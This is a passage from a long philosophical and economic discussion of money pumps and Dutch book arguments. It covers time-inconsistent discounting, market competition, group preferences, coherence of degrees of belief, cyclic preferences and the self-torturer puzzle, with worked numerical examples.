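| Day 1: (2.913, 1.456, 1.456) for (3, 2, 1) | ln 3 + ½(ln 2 + ln 1) = 1.445 | ln 2.913 + ½(ln 1.456 + ln 1.456) = 1.445 |
| Day 2: (1.835, 0.918) for the remaining (1.456, 1.456) | ln 1.456 + ½ ln 1.456 = 0.564 | ln 1.835 + ½ ln 0.918 = 0.564 |

The agent is indifferent to each trade, and Laibson assumes that it accepts when indifferent. If indifference weren't enough, the trader could add a tiny bonus from his profit, which is 0.174 units on the first trade and 0.160 on the second. The agent started with (3, 2, 1) and ends up with about (2.91, 1.84, 0.92). It has less on every day, so this is a loss whichever day's preferences matter most.

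Telling the agent about both offers in advance would not prevent the loss. By its day 1 preferences, (1.456, 1.456) is better than (1.835, 0.918), so it would wrongly expect to refuse the second offer. The trader profits because he can predict how the agent will choose on day 2 and the agent can't. This matters if the pump is meant to prove irrationality, because a fair exploiter shouldn't know more than the agent. A critic could say that a false belief about the future caused the loss, and that the preferences alone would not have caused it.

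### The same trader and a sophisticated agent

A sophisticated agent with the same preferences knows on day 1 that it will end up with twice as much on day 2 as on day 3, whatever the trader promises now. The trader therefore has to offer a stream of the form (c₁, 2x, x) that is worth at least 1.445 to the agent on day 1.

The trader wants the cheapest such stream. An extra unit on day 1 adds utility at a rate of 1/c₁, and an extra unit split 2 to 1 between days 2 and 3 adds it at a rate of 1/(3x). These rates are equal in the cheapest stream, so c₁ = 3x. Substituting this into the day 1 utility function gives x = 1. The best the trader can do is offer the agent (3, 2, 1), which it already owns, so he makes nothing.

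Laibson concludes more generally that the Dutch book doesn't arise if the agent is sophisticated. But the traders in his game offer only streams of consumption, and a trader who could also sell a promise to prevent later trades would do better. Suppose a sophisticated agent starts with consumption of (2.913, 1.456, 1.456) over three days and knows that, if a trader comes on day 2, it will accept (1.835, 0.918) for the last two days. On day 1 it wants to avoid that trade, so it would give up as much as 0.318 units of day 1 consumption to somebody who offered to keep all traders away on day 2. It would then have less on day 1 than it started with and no more on the other days. It could avoid the trade without giving anything up by refusing on day 2, but it knows it wouldn't refuse.

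This is the pump in which the exploiter asks for the money first, applied to preferences that change over time. Strotz thought it rational to pay for limits on one's own future choices, so he would not have called the payment a mistake. He wrote that he took his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. He was surprised that people don't do this more often, and his explanation was that they are unsure about their future tastes and opportunities and will also pay to keep their options open.

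### What competition changes

The naive agent lost out to a trader who had no competitors. If several traders can each move goods between days at no cost, they will outbid one another until none makes a profit. The agent can then trade one unit on any day for one unit on any other day.

| | One trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | (3, 2, 1) | (3, 2, 1) |
| After the day 1 trade | (2.91, 1.46, 1.46) | (3, 1.5, 1.5) |
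| After the day 2 trade | (2.91, 1.84, 0.92) | (3, 2, 1) |

The agent still abandons its plan, but it ends up with everything it started with. On day 1 it trades its original bundle, which it values at 1.445, for (3, 1.5, 1.5), which it values at 1.504. On day 2 it reverses the trade.

Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove a general theorem: in a competitive equilibrium, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with. Consumers may believe anything at all about their own future behaviour, so the theorem protects naive agents too. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, set out its main assumptions:

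- **Prices.** Consumers know current and future prices correctly, and these prices don't change between one day and the next.
- **Separable preferences.** On each day, the consumer's utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each day's consumption.
- **Well-behaved terms.** Each term is continuous and always rises with consumption, but by less and less.

At fixed prices, a trade swaps things of equal market value. Under these assumptions an agent also never gains by wasting wealth, because leaving more for later means consuming more on every later day. It therefore ends up with something worth as much at market prices as what it had. This means it cannot end up with less on every day, since that stream would be worth less.

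An agent whose preferences are not separable can gain by throwing wealth away. Selden and Wei describe a counterexample from Laibson and Yariv, in which cₜ is consumption on day t. On day 1 the agent cares only about c₃, but on day 2 its utility function is ln(c₁ + αc₂ + c₃) + c₂, where α lies between 0 and 1. Suppose α is ½, prices are equal and the agent owns 1 unit, due on day 3. If it has the whole unit on day 2, it will trade all of it for consumption that day and have nothing on day 3. If it has only half a unit, it will save all of it. A sophisticated agent foresees this and gets rid of half a unit on day 1. This counts as a Dutch book because the agent ends up with less than it had, but the agent does better by its day 1 preferences, since it gets half a unit on day 3 instead of nothing.

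Trading is also rarely free. *Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson 2004), an earlier version of the work, reports that once trades cost something, Dutch books are plausible only for agents with inaccurate beliefs about their own future behaviour. The three-day example shows why. Suppose each trade costs 0.01 units of that day's consumption. The naive agent pays on day 1 to move to (3, 1.5, 1.5) and pays on day 2 to move back, leaving it with (2.99, 1.99, 1). A sophisticated agent starting from (3, 2, 1) wouldn't make the first trade, because it would foresee undoing it. No trader needs to know anything about the naive agent or even make a profit, since the fee may only cover the cost of the trade.

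Competition can also hide the inconsistency. Selden and Wei show that an agent with quasi-hyperbolic discounting and logarithmic utility, whether naive or sophisticated, buys exactly what some time-consistent agent would buy. For the agent in the three-day example, their formula gives the utility function ln c₁ + ⅔ ln c₂ + ⅓ ln c₃, with a fixed weight for each day. A consistent agent with this function and 6 units to spend would also choose (3, 2, 1). An observer who saw only their consumption could not tell the two agents apart, although a trader with no competitors could exploit the naive one.

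### Harm without a Dutch book

The theorem rules out losses that leave the agent with less of everything, but Laibson's next example shows that the agent can still do badly in a competitive market.

The agent has the same three utility functions but starts with (2.5, 2, 1.5). That is again 6 units in total, and with competing traders it again ends up with (3, 2, 1). It has gained half a unit on day 1 and lost half a unit on day 3, so this is not a Dutch book. No trader has made a profit. But the agent is worse off by its own preferences on every day:

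| Utility function | With (2.5, 2, 1.5) | With (3, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1: ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃) | 1.466 | 1.445 |
| Day 2: ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃ | 0.896 | 0.693 |
| Day 3: ln c₃ | 0.405 | 0 |

The loss on day 1 equals only about 2% of that day's consumption, but by day 3 the agent has lost a third of what it would have had. All three selves prefer the original stream, so it doesn't matter here which one should judge the outcome.

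A sophisticated agent makes trades that leave it worse off from the start because it can't count on keeping (2.5, 2, 1.5). If it refused to trade on day 1, it would have 3.5 units left for the last two days, and on day 2 it would divide them in the ratio 2 to 1. The result would be about (2.5, 2.33, 1.17), which it values on day 1 at only 1.417. By consuming an extra half unit on day 1 instead of leaving it for its day 2 self to divide, the agent raises this to 1.445, which is the best it can do given how it expects to act later.

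A naive agent reaches the same outcome for a different reason. It expects the day 1 trade to give it (3, 1.5, 1.5), worth 1.504, which it sees as an improvement.

A resolute agent could refuse every trade, and all three selves would be better off than with (3, 2, 1). A sophisticated agent could get the same result by signing a binding contract on day 1. Laibson is cautious about this solution because a real contract would have to allow for many unforeseen events, would fail if a third party helped the agent get out of it, and, if irreversible, would be dangerous for anyone who might have made a mistake. Whether the agent fails the prudential test therefore depends on whether it could have signed such a contract or had enough self-control.

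A lone trader could still exploit a naive agent with these preferences, so they fail the exploitability test. But a regulator who checked this market for Dutch books would find none, even though everyone with these preferences and this starting position lost out.

### Losses when nobody is trading

Time-inconsistent agents can also harm themselves where there is no market. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes two simulated agents who discount hyperbolically and are looking for somewhere to eat. Alice, who is naive, sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and when she gets close to the shop she goes in. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the shop.

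Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give a similar case with numbers. Joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step after that is 30. The agent weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t). At the start, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home for 0. But once the agent has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it goes home. A naive agent therefore pays 1 for a membership it never uses. Skalse and Abate point out that no policy is clearly best, since the agent wants to exercise at one point and to go home at another. But judged from the start, joining and then going home is worth −1, which is worse than either alternative.

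Lattimore and Hutter use a slightly longer problem that separates all three types of agent. At the first step, the agent can take a reward of 4, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, it can take either 3 at the second step, or 1 at the second step and 3 at the third. At the first step, the agent weights rewards at the three steps by 2, 1 and 2. At the second step, it weights rewards at the last two steps by 3 and 1.

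| What the agent does | Rewards | Value at the first step |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the 4 | 4 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Continues, then takes the 3 immediately | 1, 3 | 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5 |
| Continues, then waits | 1, 1, 3 | 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 9 |

A naive agent continues because it hopes for 9. But at the second step, the immediate 3 is worth 9 to it and waiting is worth only 6, so it takes the 3 and gets the outcome it had valued at 5. A sophisticated agent foresees this and takes the 4. A resolute agent continues, waits and gets the 9.

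The losses can be much worse. In another example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can collect a single reward at any time, and the reward grows as it waits: ½ at the first step, ⅔ at the second, ¾ at the third, and so on. The agent counts the current step and the next one equally and ignores everything later. At the first step it prefers ⅔ at the next step to ½ now, so it waits. At the second it prefers ¾ at the next step to ⅔ now, so it waits again. It keeps waiting forever and never collects anything, even though at every step it would prefer taking the reward immediately to getting nothing. A geometric discounter doesn't have this problem. For example, one that multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9 for each step of delay waits two steps and takes the ¾.

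Sophistication helps here, but it doesn't settle what the agent should do. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game, and look for a policy that no player would want to depart from on its turn. They prove that at least one such policy exists under their assumptions. The waiting problem has two. Under one, the agent is disposed to collect at every odd step and gets ½ immediately. Under the other, it is disposed to collect at every even step and gets ⅔ one step later. Each policy is stable if the agent expects to follow it. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the player who moves first could choose between them, but they see the lack of a unique answer as another reason to avoid inconsistent discounting.

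How much an agent loses also depends on the problems it faces. Many game-playing programs look ahead a fixed number of moves, so they have the same kind of moving horizon that made the agent wait forever. Lattimore and Hutter note that this seems to cause serious trouble only rarely in practice, presumably because most strategic games don't keep offering a slightly better reward for waiting.

They also put a limit on the losses of agents whose discounting is only slightly inconsistent. They define regret as the value of the plan that looks best at the first step minus the value of what the agent goes on to do, both by its first-step weights. Let D(j, k) be the total difference between the agent's weights at steps j and k, added up over the steps that still lie ahead of both. If each reward is between 0 and 1, then

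regret ≤ ε + D(1, t) + D(1, 2) + D(2, 3) + … + D(t−1, t)

where t is the first step by which the original plan has no more than ε of its expected value left to come. An agent that means to discount geometrically but makes tiny rounding errors will therefore lose very little. Nor will it lose much by ignoring everything beyond a distant enough horizon.

But many small changes can add up. Lattimore and Hutter use an example to prove that the limit is close to the best possible. Their agent cares equally about every later step before a deadline but not about the current one. It could start collecting a reward of nearly 1 at every step, but it can always get slightly more per step by starting one step later, so it waits until just before the deadline and collects only one reward. Its weights at any two neighbouring steps differ in only one place, yet it loses almost everything it had planned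 to earn. So before calling an agent's inconsistency slight, one should compare the total change in its weights with the total value at stake.

### Consistent people who form an inconsistent group

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, show that time inconsistency can also come from combining the preferences of people who are each consistent. It therefore need not reflect the kind of defect in the agent that all these examples suggest.

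In one example, a household has a present bias that neither of its two members has. Constantine and Patience both discount geometrically. Constantine multiplies the value of a reward by 0.5 for each day of delay, and Patience multiplies it by 0.8. Together they choose the option with the higher sum of their two valuations. Offered 10 units of utility each today or 15 each tomorrow, they compare 10 + 10 = 20 with 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, and take the 10. If both rewards are a day further away, they compare 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 with 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35, and choose to wait for the 15.

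The bias arises because Constantine gives distant rewards so little weight that the household's choice between them depends almost entirely on Patience's view, and more so the further away they are. Jackson and Yariv prove that the bias arises whenever a group maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities, as long as the members value each day's consumption the same way and at least two members with nonzero weight discount at different rates. With discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group's weight on a reward t periods away is exactly 1/(1 + t), which is hyperbolic discounting.

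Their main theorem also covers ways of combining preferences other than adding up utilities. Suppose that a group's members have different discount factors, and that the group has a smooth utility function that respects unanimity, so that the group prefers one stream to another whenever every member does. If this function is also time-consistent, it must follow only one member's preferences. Voting doesn't avoid the difficulty, because any voting rule that respects unanimity and has no dictator will produce cycles unless the group severely restricts the streams it may choose from.

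Jackson and Yariv also asked people in a laboratory to choose streams of payments for others who discounted at different rates. About three quarters of these planners were present-biased, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent. About a third chose as if they wanted only to maximise the total, while the others also gave some weight to equality.

These results make it harder to treat time inconsistency as a fault in itself. Each member of the household has consistent preferences, and a rule that gives both a say and never overrides their unanimous wishes is hardly foolish. Jackson and Yariv suggest that a single person may also be balancing several motives with different discount rates. If so, that person's preferences can reverse without any of the motives being defective. The household or the person could still lose money to a lone trader, who can exploit their pattern of choices whatever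 the reasons for it.

However, the theorem's consistency condition requires the group to rank two rewards the same way however far off they are, which is not quite the same as requiring it to keep to its plans. *Collective intertemporal choice* separates two properties that are indistinguishable for individual discounters but differ for groups. Time consistency means keeping to one's plans, and time invariance means that preferences stay the same when the whole problem shifts to a later or earlier date.

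Constantine and Patience can stay consistent if they give up having an equal say every day. Today they plan to wait for the 15 when both rewards are at least a day away. They will abandon that plan only if they start again tomorrow with equal weights. If they keep using today's weights, Patience's valuation will count 1.6 times as much as Constantine's tomorrow, and they will carry out the plan. But her advantage grows by the same factor every day, so after ten days her valuation will count about 110 times as much as his. To stay consistent without a dictator, the household would have to let Constantine's influence fade almost to nothing. If it gives both of them an equal say every day, it will sometimes change its plans.

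## What a possible loss shows about an agent that never suffers it

Suppose a trader could exploit an agent's cyclic or time-inconsistent preferences, but nobody ever makes the offers that would do so. The agent keeps its money, so anyone who calls its preferences defective has to explain how a loss that never happens can show that they are.

One explanation is that the agent's attitudes already conflict with one another. On this view, the trader's offers only reveal the conflict, and the possible loss is a symptom of it.

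### Two prices for the same thing

This explanation comes from work on beliefs. In his 1926 essay, Ramsey wrote that if someone's degrees of belief broke the laws of probability, their choices would depend on how the options were described, which he thought absurd. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes, he mentioned the sure loss only in passing.

An example from Rabinowicz's *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books* illustrates the conflict. An agent gives A and B a probability of ½ each but gives "A or B" a probability of only ¾, even though A and B can't both be true. Let A and B be wins by two horses in the same race, and let every winning ticket pay 100. The agent values tickets on A and B at 50 each and a ticket on "A or B" at 75. A trader sells the agent the first two tickets for 100 and buys the third from it for 75. If either horse wins,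 the agent collects 100 and pays out 100, and if neither wins, no ticket pays, so the agent loses 25 in every case.

The tickets on A and on B together pay exactly what the ticket on "A or B" pays. The agent has therefore priced the same prospect at 100 under one description and 75 under another, and it would have done so even if the trader had never come.

Skyrms argued in *Coherence* (1987) that doubts about ever meeting a cunning bettor concern only the "dramatic device" and do not affect the underlying logic. The philosopher David Lewis agreed. In a passage that Levy quotes, he admitted that there aren't many "sneaky Dutchmen" and that one can refuse to deal with them. But he thought it irrational to hold two contradictory opinions about the value of one transaction, whether or not doing so is risky.

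Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, calls this fault divided-mind inconsistency. An agent has it when it gives the same thing two different evaluations at the same time and both guide its choices. Armendt thinks it is hard to find a more secure principle from which to argue that this is a flaw, and his objection doesn't rest on the losses it causes. He allows that the inconsistency may be minor and that a large enough reward for being inconsistent could outweigh it.

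Philosophers have found the whole argument hard to state exactly, a difficulty that prompted the blog post *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*. A reconstruction close to Armendt's has five steps:

1. An agent's degrees of belief fix the prices at which it would buy or sell bets.
2. If those degrees of belief break the laws of probability, somebody could combine bets at those prices into a Dutch book.
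3. The Dutch book is possible because the agent values the same option differently under different descriptions.
4. Valuing the same option in two ways at the same time is a defect, whatever it costs.
5. So degrees of belief that break the laws of probability are defective, even in an agent that never bets.

Step 2 is a mathematical theorem, so the dispute is about the other premises. In 1955 Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse of step 2, that nobody can make a Dutch book of this kind against an agent that obeys the laws.

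### Whether the agent values one thing twice

The agent at the races might pay 50 for either ticket alone but refuse to pay 100 for both. Then it doesn't value the pair at 100, so it no longer puts two prices on the same prospect. Rabinowicz points out that the value of a whole often differs from the sum of the values of its parts. A knife is more useful than a fork, but a knife and fork are more useful than two knives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man with 4 dollars who needs 2 for the bus. He might make either of two 2-dollar bets but not both, because he could end up walking home. Armendt thinks values add up often enough for the argument to work. This is most plausible when the sums are small compared with what the agent owns.

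Sometimes a single valuation exposes an agent to a certain loss. A person who hasn't heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved may be 90% sure that it is true. If she sold a trader a ticket for 90 that pays 100 if the theorem is true, she would be certain to lose 10. Her doubt is still reasonable given what she knows.

Christensen (1996), in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, objects instead to the link between beliefs and prices in step 1. He imagines agents who have beliefs but no preferences at all. If one of them thought P more likely than "P or Q", it would surely be making a mistake, yet it would have no prices that could conflict. He therefore proposes that beliefs justify prices, whether or not they produce them. Other things being equal, somebody who is two-thirds sure of a claim is justified in thinking it fair to risk $200 to win $100 on it, even if they would never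 take the bet. If a single set of beliefs justifies odds that guarantee a loss, and we can work this out without knowing any facts about the world, something is wrong with the beliefs.

Christensen doesn't offer this as a conclusive proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that beliefs justify bets only together with preferences, so the sure loss can't show that the beliefs alone are at fault.

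### From beliefs to preferences

Preferences are already tendencies to choose, so connecting them to choices doesn't require betting prices. But it is harder to show that an agent with cyclic preferences has valued the same thing twice, because it has compared three different pairs, once each.

We can find a conflict like Ramsey's only by comparing the three trades in the opening story with the single trade they add up to. The agent accepts each of the three, but it would refuse a single trade that left it with A and 3 fewer units. A defender of the exploitability test can say that whether the agent accepts a deal depends on how the trader divides it up. A critic can reply that the agent never accepted the whole deal, just as the man with 4 dollars never agreed to both bets.

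The charge is weaker still against time-inconsistent preferences. Someone who plans to wait for 110 and then takes 100 on day 30 values the same choice in two ways, but at different times. Armendt and Skyrms extended their reading to changes of belief, arguing that an agent may already be committed to a faulty rule for changing its mind. Christensen replies that an agent can be disposed to change in some way without endorsing the change. He might be disposed to feel sure that a friend will quit smoking as soon as he hears the friend is trying, but not now regard that confidence as reasonable. Present-biased agents are usually in this position, since they either don't expect the reversal or would like to prevent it.

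Even a perfectly reasonable person can be open to a sure loss. Rabinowicz discusses one such case, with numbers from Christensen. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that brainwashing will leave her no more than 50% confident of some claim A tomorrow. She now thinks A would still be 75% likely in that case. Today a trader sells her two bets. One costs 1 and pays 5 if the brainwashing works. The other costs 15 and pays 20 if A is true, but he will refund the 15 if the brainwashing doesn't work. If it does work, he will pay her 10 tomorrow for a bet under which she owes him 20 if A is true.

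| | Brainwashing works, A true | Brainwashing works, A false | Brainwashing fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the brainwashing | +4 | +4 | −1 |
| Refundable bet on A | +5 | −15 | 0 |
| Tomorrow's bet on A | −10 | +10 | No offer |
| Total | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Foresight won't protect her if the trader intends to make tomorrow's offer regardless of what she does today, and adds a tiny bonus to each bet. By her own estimate, today's bets then leave her slightly better off on average, whatever she does tomorrow.

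Someone who expects to be brainwashed, and so distrusts her future beliefs, violates the Reflection principle, which requires people to trust their own future beliefs. But it would be foolish for her to adopt the brainwasher's opinions in advance just to avoid a possible sure loss. The possibility of a sure loss is therefore not enough to show a fault in an agent; the loss has to be traced to one. Mahtani (2014), in *Dutch books, coherence, and logical consistency*, proposes that a Dutch book shows incoherence only if the agent would accept bets that lose under every interpretation of the claims involved. By this standard, the Dutch book argument for the laws of probability succeeds, but the one for Reflection fails.

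### A reason for precautions

MacIver (2016), in *Against Dutch Book Arguments*, treats the possible loss as a practical danger to be weighed against the burden of avoiding it. An agent that acts on cyclic preferences may meet someone who exploits them, just as a person who goes outside may meet an attacker, but the risk of attack isn't a good argument for staying indoors forever.

MacIver thinks avoiding cyclic preferences could be very demanding, because an agent would need to know how all its options compare and might have to solve problems beyond its computing power. The danger of being exploited seems small, since most people who ask about our preferences are neutral or want to cooperate. An easier precaution is to stop trading once the agent notices a money pump. Investors have more reason to remove their cycles as they find them.

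How much an agent should spend on removing a cycle from its preferences depends heavily on how much it could lose. Suppose an agent cares only about its average result and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting a trader who would take 3 units from it. It should spend no more than 0.003 units on removing the cycle. If the trader would instead use the pump that takes just over $1 million at once, the agent should be willing to spend up to about $1,000.

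The agent's pricing mistake could also earn it money. If the trader at the races bought the first two tickets from the agent for a total of 100 and sold it the third for 75, the agent would gain 25 whatever happened. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a Czech book. If the possibility of a sure loss counts against the agent's beliefs, the possibility of a sure gain seems to count in their favour. Hájek responds by assuming that agents accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. Any agent can then make a sure gain from a generous bettor, but only one that breaks the laws of probability will accept a sure loss. This doesn't show how likely the agent is to be offered either kind of bet.

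MacIver's point about cooperation is incomplete, however, because cyclic preferences can also cost an agent money when the other party is generous. Rabinowicz reverses the pump by offering the agent a small reward for swapping A for B, another for swapping B for C and a third for swapping C for A. The offers stop at the first refusal. If the agent accepted them all, it would have A and three rewards. But at each step it prefers what it already holds to the alternative plus the reward, so it refuses the first swap and keeps A with no reward. MacIver could reply that this series of offers is rare too, and that missing the rewards is just one of the disadvantages to be weighed.

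None of this counts against Armendt's claim that valuing one thing in two ways is a defect whether or not it causes harm. MacIver gives good reasons not to put much effort into repairing harmless preferences. But to conclude that these preferences aren't defective, one also has to hold that harm is the only standard for judging preferences.

### Faulty preferences or a faulty way of deciding

Rabinowicz found that nobody can exploit an agent that reasons competently and prefers being better off, unless it decides about the offers one by one. This makes it harder to say what the fault would be. A single bet is enough to exploit the seller of the ticket on Fermat's Last Theorem, but only because she doesn't recognise a logical truth, so her case is consistent with the finding.

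Exploitation therefore needs both conflicting attitudes and separate decisions. The philosopher Isaac Levi (not Yair Levy) first argued that being pumped over time shows no irrationality. When the first offer comes, the agent can't choose to refuse all three, because it can only predict what it will do later. It never passes over a better option that it has at the time. Levi compared its losses to a tax, and said that changing one's preferences to avoid the tax is like deciding that grapes one can't reach are sour.

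Rabinowicz answered by changing the example so that the agent could settle the whole series at the start but never considers doing so. Levi replied that this agent is irrational whatever its preferences, because it ignores options it has. Rabinowicz thinks this demands too much, since everybody ignores most of the combinations open to them. He suggests a weaker rule. If some available alternative to an action is better whatever happens, anyone who considers the action should also consider at least one such alternative. The agent obeys this rule because, although refusing everything is better than accepting everything, it never considers accepting everything as a single option.

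If Rabinowicz is right, deciding separately is often sensible, and his advice to avoid cycles when doing so matters most for choices spread over time. People can easily consider simultaneous bets together, but they often can't control what they will do next year. Rabinowicz therefore finds the classic Dutch book, in which all the bets are offered at once, less compelling than versions that take time. Armendt finds the simultaneous case clearer because it leaves no room for a change of mind. Which exploit is better evidence depends on whether one wants to give advice or find an inconsistency.

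An agent that will never meet a trader doesn't need Rabinowicz's safeguard. Rabinowicz still thinks transitivity has a strong claim to be a requirement of rationality, but on other grounds. The preferences themselves are to blame only if some fault remains when the agent makes a single decision about everything.

### Offering all three options at once

Gustafsson proposed an argument of this kind in 2013. The department head offers Mr. S. all three posts at once and lets him choose one, so there is no series of trades and Mr. S. pays nothing. But whichever post he takes, he prefers another, and Davidson and colleagues had already argued that such a choice can't be rational. Foresight and resolute planning don't help, because he has no later trades to foresee or refuse. Isaac Levi also regarded this as the real objection to cycles.

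Levy replies that the argument assumes too much about how Mr. S. ranks the posts when all three are available. His preferences came from choices between two posts. The department head can force him to choose from all three, and he will then take one, but he need not prefer another to it. Broome's traveller, whom Levy calls Maurice, can happily choose Rome when home and mountaineering are also available, because going there will make him look cultured rather than cowardly.

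Maurice's cycle may be only apparent, since staying at home means something different to him depending on what he turns down. Levy considers instead an agent who has no good reason to distinguish "C rather than A" from "C rather than B", and whose preferences really are cyclic. He argues that even this agent might view C differently when both A and B are available, and be content with A. The old objections to the money pump then apply again. Few agents will face an unsatisfying choice, and those who might can avoid it by choosing in some other way, perhaps at random, while keeping their cyclic preferences. But Levy doesn't explain why the agent may care about having rejected two options if it has no reason to care which one it rejected. Without an explanation, viewing C differently in this case may be a fault too.

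Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, argues that a single choice leaves no room for a cycle. On this view, if Mr. S. chooses once from three posts, the one he takes is the one he most prefers. He could prefer another only if he had shown this in earlier choices, but then the case involves choices over time, and his ability to learn and plan matters again. This reply depends on the theory of revealed preference, on which choices determine what an agent prefers. Davidson and colleagues treat choices only as evidence of preferences, and their reason for doing so suggests that preferences are standing tendencies. If so, Mr. S. can have all three preferences in the cycle before he chooses anything, even if it takes several choices to display them.

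Piper's objection is therefore less damaging than Levy's. A tendency to choose one way from each pair doesn't settle what to choose from three, so Gustafsson's argument needs the further premise that a preference between two options still counts against choosing the less preferred one when a third is available. Anyone who thinks a cycle is a fault even if no trader ever exploits it has to defend that premise, while anyone who denies the premise has to explain why the third option makes a difference. Maurice can explain this, because he cares about looking cowardly. Mr. S. would find it harder, since each post has the same rank and salary however many posts are on offer.

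## Choosing a measure of being worse off

An agent fails the prudential test when it ends up worse off than it could have been. The obvious measure of this is the agent's own preferences, but if they are cyclic, every choice from the cycle counts as harming the agent, even if it never loses any money. Like Mr. S. with his three posts, the agent always prefers another option in the cycle to the one it chose, and getting a less preferred option counts as harm by this measure.

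This measure can't distinguish the agent in the opening story from one that sends the trader away and keeps A. The first ends up with A and 3 fewer units but would rather have plain A, while the second keeps plain A but would rather have C. A useful measure has to show that the first agent did worse.

### A narrower kind of loss

The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou argues that the same problem undermines a common reading of the money-pump argument. On this reading, the argument's premise is that it is irrational to make choices that lead to a dispreferred option, meaning one that the agent likes less than another it could have had. Every option in a cycle is dispreferred to another, so the premise already implies that every choice from a cycle is irrational. If a rational agent always has at least one permissible choice, it follows that cyclic preferences are irrational, and the argument doesn't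 need the trader's offers. Anyone who thinks cyclic preferences can be rational must already reject the premise, so the argument begs the question against them.

Gustafsson responded by leaving out the trades, but Andreou keeps them and looks for a less controversial premise. In *Preferences*, Thoma (2024) quotes one from Andreou's *Choosing Well* (2023). According to this premise, it is irrational to make choices that lead to one option when another differs from it in only one respect and the agent prefers the other in that respect.

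The agent that loses 3 units violates this principle, because it could have had A without losing the money. Mr. S. doesn't violate it by taking any of the three posts for free, since they differ in both rank and salary. People who accept cyclic preferences can therefore accept the principle. For them, the money pump shows only that an agent with cyclic preferences shouldn't always follow its preference between the options in front of it.

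Defenders of the money-pump argument describe the loss in much the same way. Dougherty writes of an agent that is financially worse off and no better off in any respect. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes that the point is that the agent ends up with something strictly worse than it could have had, not that it loses money.

Nobody else has to gain from such a loss. Even if Ahmed is right that Cantwell's pump isn't exploitation, the agent pays for something it could have had for free on another branch. Andreou's principle implies that the agent does worse than it could have.

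### The self-torturer

Most bad outcomes are better than the alternative in at least one respect, so Andreou's principle doesn't apply to them. The standard example is the man in Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). At the start of each week, he may try out all 1,001 settings before deciding whether to go up by one. He would need 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, to reach the top setting, and he can find out in advance how much it will hurt.

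A simple model shows how his preferences form a circle. Suppose the value to him of living at setting s is 30√s − s, and he can't feel a difference of fewer than 50 settings. The first term is the benefit of the money, which grows more slowly as he gets richer. The second is the pain, which grows by the same amount with each step. He prefers the setting with more money when two settings feel the same, and the one with the higher value otherwise.

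| Setting | Money | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 0 |
| 225 | $2,250,000 | 225 |
| 226 | $2,260,000 | 224.999 |
| 900 | $9,000,000 | 0 |
| 1000 | $10,000,000 | −51 |

The best setting is 225. But he can't feel the difference between 225 and 226, so he takes another $10,000. He does the same every week until he reaches 1000, where he would rather be back at 0.

Andreou's principle doesn't explain what has gone wrong, because setting 1000 differs from setting 0 in both money and pain. Andreou (2015), in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, therefore looks for a different explanation. She can't say that 1000 is near the bottom of the self-torturer's ranking, because his preferences are circular and the ranking has no bottom. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh concluded that a man who really has these preferences should go all the way to 1000, since stopping at any earlier setting would leave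 him worse off than going one setting higher.

Andreou's solution relies on the self-torturer's ability to judge each setting by itself as terrible, poor, good or great, as well as to compare settings. The ranking of these categories isn't circular. Andreou proposes that, unless something unexpected happens, a rational series of choices won't leave an agent in a lower category than it could have reached. The self-torturer should therefore stop at a great setting, even though he would prefer the next one up. The rule has to cover the whole series of choices because the boundaries between categories are vague, and no single step takes him clearly from one to the next.

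### Whether categories do better than preferences

Thoma doubts that Andreou needs the categories. Preferences may be enough if the agent considers everything it could end up with. Some rules for choosing from a cycle don't help because they allow every option in it. But Ahmed's self-regulating agents can use a stricter rule, which removes an option if another beats both it and everything it beats. This rule always leaves at least one option.

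In the model, the man prefers setting 225 to every other setting except 226 to 274, which feel the same to him as 225 and pay more. He prefers setting 1000 only to settings 951 through 999, and he prefers 225 to all of those too, so the rule removes 1000. It also removes every setting below 181 or above 323 for similar reasons. The remaining settings are all within 9 units of the best.

The comparison has to include all the options that were available at the start. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes an agent that applies the rule afresh at each offer and still pays the trader. By the last offer, the agent can no longer get A, so the rule allows it to choose A−. Someone who measures harm by comparing only the options still available would miss this loss too.

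Thoma's other objection applies to both preferences and categories. People usually decide between complicated options by considering features such as how much pain and money each involves. Thoma calls attitudes to these features partial attitudes. A preference between two settings sums up many partial attitudes, as does the judgement that a setting is great, and either summary can be mistaken. An agent who prefers A− to A, or who judges A− great and A merely good, would still be wrong to take A−, which has less money and nothing to make up for it. Thoma concludes that partial attitudes are the true standard and that preferences and categories are useful but fallible summaries of them.

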